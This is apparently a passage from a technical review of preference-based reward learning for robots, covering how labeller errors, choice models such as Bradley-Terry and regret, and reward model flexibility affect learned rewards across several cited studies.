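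Removing errors can even remove information. In 2022 Knox and colleagues proved this for partial return with a gamble. A robot can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A labeller who always picks the higher partial return prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The robot therefore can't learn from these answers whether to gamble, which is worthwhile only if the prize is above 10. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model makes more mistakes when rewards are close, so with enough answers, the robot could work out the size of the prize from how often they occur.

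Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people had to learn a second task afterwards. The regret group did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2. A simpler explanation is that training may have had little room to improve the fit. The untrained control group's answers already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return, which agrees with the 2022 finding.

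Changing the question was easier but less predictable. In a version of the delivery task where tunnels sent the van to random places, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider how the segment turned out and what could follow. Instead, it significantly moved their answers towards the regret rule, which ignores good and bad luck in tasks that involve chance.

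The researchers also excluded many participants here, including 33 of 60 in the experiment with new questions. In the main training experiment they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They therefore compared nearly everyone trained in regret with only the control participants who had passed the checks, which doesn't favour training. Because of these exclusions, none of the results show how well the methods work on people who misunderstand the task.

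### Could training replace what people want?

Training people to answer as a model assumes could make their answers easier to explain by removing what they care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change a person's reward function, only how the person uses it to choose between segments. On this view, if the labeller and the program both use partial return, the program can infer the reward from the answers.

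The experiments can't test this reply for personal preferences, because the researchers assigned the reward. But participants did rate how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). In the main training experiment, the average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. So people taught partial return seem to have followed a rule they often thought picked the wrong path.

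Training labellers to follow a rule is harmless if the program accounts for the rule and the rule covers everything that matters. But a labeller's own preferences may depend on things the rule leaves out. Suppose the coffee robot hesitates in front of a person before passing at a safe distance, and the labeller finds the hesitation unnerving. A labeller trained to judge only by adding up distances may ignore it. The answers would then fit the model better because they left out a real preference.

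Researchers could test whether this happens by having trained and untrained people teach a robot their own preferences, then judge its behaviour in new situations, as Basu and colleagues did with their simulated car. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' evidence so far comes entirely from simulated grids, and they list robotics among the areas for future work.

### When the reward function is too simple

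Researchers can also keep people's answers unchanged and give the program a more flexible reward function. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a Fetch robot that played a version of mini-golf. Ten people aged 19 to 28 each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the two features of its reward function.

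A weighted sum of speed and angle can favour faster or slower shots, and shots further to the left or right, but not a medium speed or a shot down the middle, because the score only rises or only falls as each feature increases. The highest-scoring shot is therefore always near a corner of the area the robot can reach, even if a person's favourite target is in the centre.

Suppose a labeller likes a middle shot best. She compares it once with a shot to the left and once with a shot to the right, and picks the middle both times. If the angle is −1 for left, 0 for middle and 1 for right, her first answer implies a positive weight on angle and her second a negative one. The weight that best fits both answers is 0, which gives each of them a probability of 50%. The program treats her as someone who is guessing or doesn't care about the angle, though she has a clear preference and made no mistakes.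 Asking the same questions again only makes the program more confident that the weight is 0.

In the study, each person answered 50 comparisons. Each of three methods learned from 15 of them, and the last five, chosen at random, tested the methods' predictions. One method fitted a weighted sum, and the other two fitted a Gaussian process, which can represent a reward that peaks in the middle.

| | Weighted sum, information gain | Gaussian process, random questions | Gaussian process, information gain |
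|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers predicted correctly | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 |

The Gaussian process with information gain was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < .05). The ratings are the more convincing result, because with five test questions per person, the difference in predictions is about 37 correct predictions out of 50 instead of 31.

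The flexible reward alone didn't improve predictions, since it did no better than the weighted sum when its questions were random. The wrong reward model also affects which questions the robot asks. A program that assumes a weighted sum predicts that the best shots are near the edges, so it keeps asking about those, including some that miss the target area. The labeller then gets few chances to show that she prefers the middle.

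The task was also chosen to expose this weakness. If the features had included the distance to each target, a weighted sum could have described people's scores much better. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. A Gaussian process is also slow to compute with many features.

Repeating questions would help distinguish a poor model from a careless labeller. If a labeller repeats 95% of her answers but the best weighted sum matches only 60% of them, most of the apparent noise comes from the model. If a Gaussian process fitted to the same answers does no better, she may be responding to something the robot doesn't measure, or judging clips by what she expects to happen next. Neither the delivery studies nor the mini-golf study reports how consistently people answered repeated questions,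 so we don't know how much of the remaining error was theirs.

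## What wrong labels cost a learned reward

To measure how label errors affect a learned reward, researchers have to vary the number of errors and keep everything else the same. User studies rarely do this, because people can't follow an instruction to be wrong 10% of the time and otherwise answer naturally. It is possible with simulated teachers, because their answers come from a programmed reward, so researchers can set how many are wrong and know which ones.

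### Five faults in a simulated teacher

Earlier tests often used simulated teachers that never made an error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic and built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with a simulated teacher that could answer imperfectly in five ways. Two of its four tasks use walking robots, and the other two use a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole.

| Fault | What the teacher does | Setting | Wrong labels? |
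|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Answers by the Bradley-Terry model | β = 1 | Yes, mostly on near-ties |
| Short-sightedness | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | Weight falls by 10% per step back from the end | Yes, the same ones every time |
| Mistakes | Reverses its answer with a fixed probability | 10% | Yes, on any pair |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips score low | A minimum score | No |
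| Ties | Answers "equal" when the scores are close | A minimum difference | No |

Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, so none of their teachers was both careless and short-sighted.

Random choice and mistakes both add noise, but only random choice fits the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and the teacher reverses 10% of its answers on every pair. The odds are then 9 to 1 for both A over B and B over C. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds to predict 81 to 1 for A over C, but this teacher's odds are only 9 to 1. *Residual Reward Models*, which tested both kinds of teacher, describes such mistakes as labels that no reward function can explain.

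The error rate at β = 1 also depends on the task, because β multiplies the difference in reward between the two clips. The arm tasks can give up to 10 points per step, so a clip of 50 steps can score 500. A difference of only 5 points reduces the error rate to 0.7%.

Of the five teachers, only the short-sighted one repeats its errors. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for every step of good movement, and the teacher compares two 50-step clips. In the first, the robot moves well for 40 steps and then stumbles for 10. In the second, it stumbles for 40 steps and then moves well for 10. The programmed reward is 40 for the first clip and 10 for the second. The short-sighted teacher scores them 3.4 and 6.5, so it picks the second clip every time.

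Lee and colleagues tried two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. Both fit a neural network to the answers while the robot is still practising, then train the robot on the resulting reward. The methods did fairly well when the teacher answered perfectly, skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly when it chose randomly or made mistakes. On the four-legged walking robot, a teacher that skipped or declared ties was more useful than a perfect one that always picked a side. Lee and colleagues don't mention the short-sighted teacher when they discuss the comparison.

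### The loss at each error rate

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cite the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues for a 20% fall in PEBBLE's performance when 10% of labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues present the comparison as a chart and don't give the 20% figure in their discussion of it. The figure was probably read from the chart, and it describes one method as it stood in 2021.

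Xie and colleagues reversed up to 30% of a simulated teacher's answers in three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on two legs, and getting a humanoid robot to stand up. They compared their own method, batch cutting, with one that learns rewards the way PEBBLE does. The table shows each score as a fraction of what the same method scored without errors.

| Task | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
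|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | PEBBLE-style | 71% | 36% | 30% |
| Pole | Batch cutting | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| Walker | PEBBLE-style | 95% | 90% | 62% |
| Walker | Batch cutting | 96% | 97% | 91% |
| Humanoid | PEBBLE-style | 80% | 79% | 65% |
| Humanoid | Batch cutting | 110% | 88% | 79% |

When 10% of labels were wrong, the PEBBLE-style method lost between 5% and 29%, depending on the task, so no single figure, such as 20%, describes it. Each value averages only five runs, so some of the differences are due to chance, including the apparent improvement to 110%.

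Wrong answers reduce the information a robot gets, even if its program handles errors perfectly. If both answers to a question are equally likely, an error-free answer gives 1 bit of information. When the teacher reverses answers at random, each answer gives only 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate, 0.28 bits at 20% and 0.12 bits at 30%. To get the same information, the robot therefore needs about twice as many answers at 10% and more than eight times as many at 30%.

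A small rise in the share of wrong labels can greatly reduce how often a robot succeeds. In *Residual Reward Models*, a simulated arm trained with a method called MRN to press a button succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 2% of the time when 15% were. The researchers then added a prior reward, a rough guess written in advance that favoured moving the hand to the button and the button to its target. When the program learned only a correction to this guess, the success rates rose to 99% and 46%, respectively.

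The prior probably helps because it still points the arm towards the button when the labels are misleading. It doesn't fully explain the success, since robots trained on a prior alone reached at most 60% in a separate test. The quality of the prior also matters, as the success rates were 47% and 29% with one learned from demonstrations.

The first-time labellers in the FARPLS study had an estimated slip rate of about 12% with the plain interface. This is between the two error rates tested on the arm, whose best version fell from 99% at the lower rate to 46% at the higher. The comparison is loose, because people probably slip most on near-ties, where a wrong answer does little harm. Still, testing only at 10% would have made the method look safer than it is.

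### Keeping a reward that some answers contradict

Batch cutting rules out candidate rewards, as Wilde and colleagues' program for traffic rules does, but it can allow for wrong answers. Xie and colleagues collect answers in batches of ten and give each candidate one vote for every answer it agrees with. The program would keep only the candidates with ten votes if it treated every answer as correct, but it keeps those with eight or more if it allows for 20% errors.

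Suppose two of the ten answers are false. The true reward matches the other eight, so the program keeps it without having to identify the false ones. But some wrong candidates also match eight answers, so the program probably needs more answers to eliminate them.

The candidates are neural networks, so the program can't list them all. It searches for 16 that have passed every batch so far and plans the robot's movements using their average. For the next batch, it picks pairs of clips on which the 16 disagree.

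Xie and colleagues prove that the true reward is not eliminated as long as no batch contains more false answers than the program allows for. Their main experiments met this condition more reliably than people would. They set the allowance to the actual error rate and reversed a random selection of labels within each batch, so at an error rate of 20%, each batch of ten seems to have contained exactly two false labels. If a person made errors independently at that rate, about one batch in three would contain three or more, and the chance that ten batches in a row stay within the allowance would be 2%.

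Increasing the allowance to three false answers per batch would raise that chance to 28%. In a test on the walker with 20% false labels, an allowance of 30% made little difference to performance, but an allowance of zero made it much worse. So users of the method need a rough upper limit on the error rate, but not the exact rate.

The method was less robust on a four-legged robot that had to stand on its hind legs. A robot using the true reward scored −31. Batch cutting scored −44 without errors and −76 with them, while the PEBBLE-style method scored −62 without errors and −101 with them. The paper gives the error rate as 20% in one place and 10% in another.

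Systematic errors are harder to tolerate than random ones. If a labeller overlooks the laptop in the coffee task, and half the questions in a batch depend on it, the true reward may get only five votes. It would then be eliminated even if the method allowed for 30% wrong answers. Questions may also get harder for a person as the candidate rewards become more alike, whereas the simulated teacher's error rate stays at 20% however similar the two clips are.

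Other methods try to identify the false labels. Xie and colleagues describe one that trains a second program to recognise and remove them. When the labels come from real people, such a filter could also remove sincere answers that conflict with the rest.

Error rates from different papers aren't always comparable either. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a program learn from unlabelled recordings how a robot's actions affect where it ends up, then use comparisons to find the behaviour the teacher preferred. On the four-legged robot, the program's performance declined gradually as noise increased, and it still beat the other methods at 20% noise. But according to the paper's appendix, a corrupted preference became either a reversed answer or a tie. If both were equally likely, 20% noise reversed only 10% of the clear preferences, half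 as many as in Xie and colleagues' test.

### Human labels for a simulated hand

Yang and colleagues also trained on labels from people, for a task in which a simulated human-like hand turns a pen to a target position. The pen-human dataset contained movements from human demonstrations, and pen-cloned contained movements from a program trained to imitate those demonstrations. The labels contradicted the programmed reward in 60% of cases for pen-human and 55% for pen-cloned.

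The labels come from *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), whose main experiments used what it calls "real human preferences" for mazes, walking robots and robot arms. That description doesn't tell us who labelled the pen movements, how much they knew about robots or what instructions they had. Without the instructions, we can't tell whether the labellers were trying to answer according to the programmed reward.

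Ordinary slips can't explain these rates. A labeller who shares the programmed reward but slips on 12% of answers contradicts it only 12% of the time, and even pure guessing gives a rate of 50% in the long run. A labeller who stays above 50% must favour something that tends to conflict with the reward, such as smooth movements that leave the pen further from its target.

But the samples are small. Yang and colleagues list 100 labelled pairs for the pen task. If each dataset has 100 pairs, random guessing would land at least as far from 50% as the pen-human labels about 6% of the time, and at least as far as the pen-cloned labels about 37% of the time. Together, the two datasets would have 115 contradictions in 200 pairs, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The data therefore rule out labellers who mostly share the programmed reward, but are only weak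 evidence of labellers who oppose it. Answers unrelated to the reward would fit almost as well. Those answers could come from guessing or from careful judgments about something else, and repeating the questions would show which.

Ties could also inflate the rates. Kim and colleagues' labels can include ties, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they counted them. If people agreed with the reward on 40 pairs, disagreed on 35 and called 25 equal, counting ties as contradictions would give a rate of 60%, even though people who chose a clip agreed with the reward more often than they disagreed. Yang and colleagues also describe the pen task's reward as sparse, so both clips in a pair may earn the same score, and any choice between them might then count as a contradiction.

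Researchers should also rule out a coding error, which could produce a contradiction rate above 50%. Kim and colleagues record a preference for the second clip as 1 and for the first as 0. Yang and colleagues record the first as 1, the second as −1 and a tie as 0. Accidentally swapping the two clips would turn a contradiction rate of 40% into 60%, though neither paper gives any sign that this happened.

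Yang and colleagues call the labels "exceptionally noisy" and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method in this task. To support this, they added errors to simulated labels for the four-legged robot, and all the methods did worse as the noise approached 50%. But these errors were random, so the simulation resembles the pen task only if the people labeling it were guessing.

Label noise alone doesn't explain the training results either. On pen-human, three methods that used human labels scored 76, 70 and 5, so the score depended heavily on the method. The two better methods may have done well mainly by staying close to the recorded movements. Retraining them on randomly shuffled labels would show how much the human labels contributed.

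### When the lower score looks better

The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* had a more visible reason to contradict the programmed reward, because some higher-scoring movements looked clumsy. The paper doesn't report how often they contradicted it, so the rate can't be compared with the pen data. The volunteers could see the scores, which probably made them contradict the reward less often.

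The volunteers were teaching a simulated arm to open a window. Each had a short practice round before labelling, and each training run used 400 questions. In the paper's main tests, simulated teachers answered 5,000 questions to teach an arm to press a button. At the pace of the FARPLS plain group, 400 answers would take about 80 minutes and 5,000 would take about 17 hours.

With 400 answers, PEBBLE performed poorly. The method with a prior reward, here the distance between hand and window, learned faster and succeeded more often over five runs. People were evidently able to teach the task even when their answers contradicted the programmed reward. A run counted as a success if the window opened, which is compatible with a preference for tidy movements. A program that treated every answer contradicting the programmed reward as an error and corrected it would move the robot closer to that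 reward and further from what people liked.

### Pooling ratings from 50 people

If people make different errors, combining their answers should cancel out some of the errors. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tested this on existing data from 50 people who had watched programs learn three simple video games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide-and-seek). Each person continuously rated the play from −1 to 1, for five minutes in bowling and ten minutes in each of the other games.

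Ji and Chen show pairs of nearly identical moments that the same person rated very differently at different times. They suspect that people first rewarded a program for exploring and later expected it to reach the goal. The examples fit this explanation, but Ji and Chen don't measure how much of the inconsistency comes from rising expectations and how much from inattention.

The first remedy was to compare ratings only within five-second windows, in which a person's standards should stay about the same. Each window has ten ratings, which make 45 pairs, and the program treats a pair as tied if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then learns a separate reward for each person. The second remedy was to take a vote among all 50 learned rewards on each pair of clips, then train a new reward on each clip's share of the votes.

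With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual rewards led to better play than a program that learned to predict the raw ratings. With all 50 people, the individual rewards did slightly worse than that program in the treasure game. Voting did best in all three games with either group, and in the treasure game and hide-and-seek it even beat expert-designed rewards. Ji and Chen show the gains as curves and don't state their size.

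Voting draws on 50 people's data, so more data could explain its advantage over individual rewards. To check, Ji and Chen also trained a single reward on everyone's comparisons. It did better than voting in bowling but worse in the other two games, so how the program combines people's answers matters as well as how many people there are. Recording the share of votes for each side also worked better than recording only which side won.

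People with low test scores sided with the majority almost as often as those with high scores. The top 15 and bottom 15 scorers each made up 30% of the group, and they cast 30–31% and 29–30% of the winning votes, respectively. This suggests that the rewards learned from the two sets of people ranked play similarly, but siding with the majority doesn't prove that a reward is accurate.

Voting only cancels errors that people don't share. If each of 50 people independently picks the better clip 60% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each picks it 40% of the time, as the pen-human rate would imply if ties played no part, the majority is right about 8% of the time. Voting would also be inappropriate for personal preferences. Players of a treasure game share a goal, but people may reasonably disagree about how close a robot should carry hot coffee to them.

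### Do simulated errors resemble human ones?

A slip of the finger resembles a random reversal, and the Bradley-Terry model describes guessing on a near-tie. But how often people contradict a programmed reward seems to depend heavily on whether they know what it is. The experts in Kompatscher and colleagues' study, who knew the target behaviour, contradicted the reward in 12.8% of plain comparisons. For the pen, where the instructions are unknown, the rate was more than four times as high.

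Kim and colleagues provide further evidence that some apparent noise in human labels has a pattern. The partial return model weights every step equally, whereas theirs can give more weight to striking moments and take earlier events into account. They trained both models on the same human labels, along with a third that accounted for earlier events but weighted all steps equally.

| Average score | Equal weights, each step alone | Equal weights, with earlier events | Kim and colleagues' model | Programmed reward, no labels |
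|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Walking robots | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Robot arms | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

In the maze and walking tasks, changing the model recovered most of the performance that seemed to be lost with human labels. No model could have recovered this much if the labels had been full of random reversals. Part of the gain may come from a better neural network rather than a better description of how people judge. The arm tasks show little difference.

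The errors of *B-Pref*'s short-sighted teacher follow a simple pattern, but the later robustness tests by Xie and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used random errors. The same error rate can have very different effects depending on whether the errors are random. Suppose one labeller has a 30% chance of giving the wrong answer each time, whatever the pair. If the robot asks about each pair 100 times, about 70 answers will be right, and it can learn the correct order. A second labeller is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, which differ mainly in a feature the labeller overlooks. Both have an error rate of 30%, but asking the second labeller again only makes the robot more certain of the wrong order on those pairs.

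When a method tolerates 30% false labels in simulation, the result therefore applies to people like the first labeller. It is little evidence about people like the second, and a robot that learns from one person can't use the error rate to distinguish the two. A more realistic test would use errors that people made. Researchers who assign a reward, as in the *CRED* study, could record which features differed between the two trajectories whenever someone answers wrongly. They could then build a simulated teacher that makes the same errors on the same kinds of pairs, and compare it with one that makes as many errors at random.
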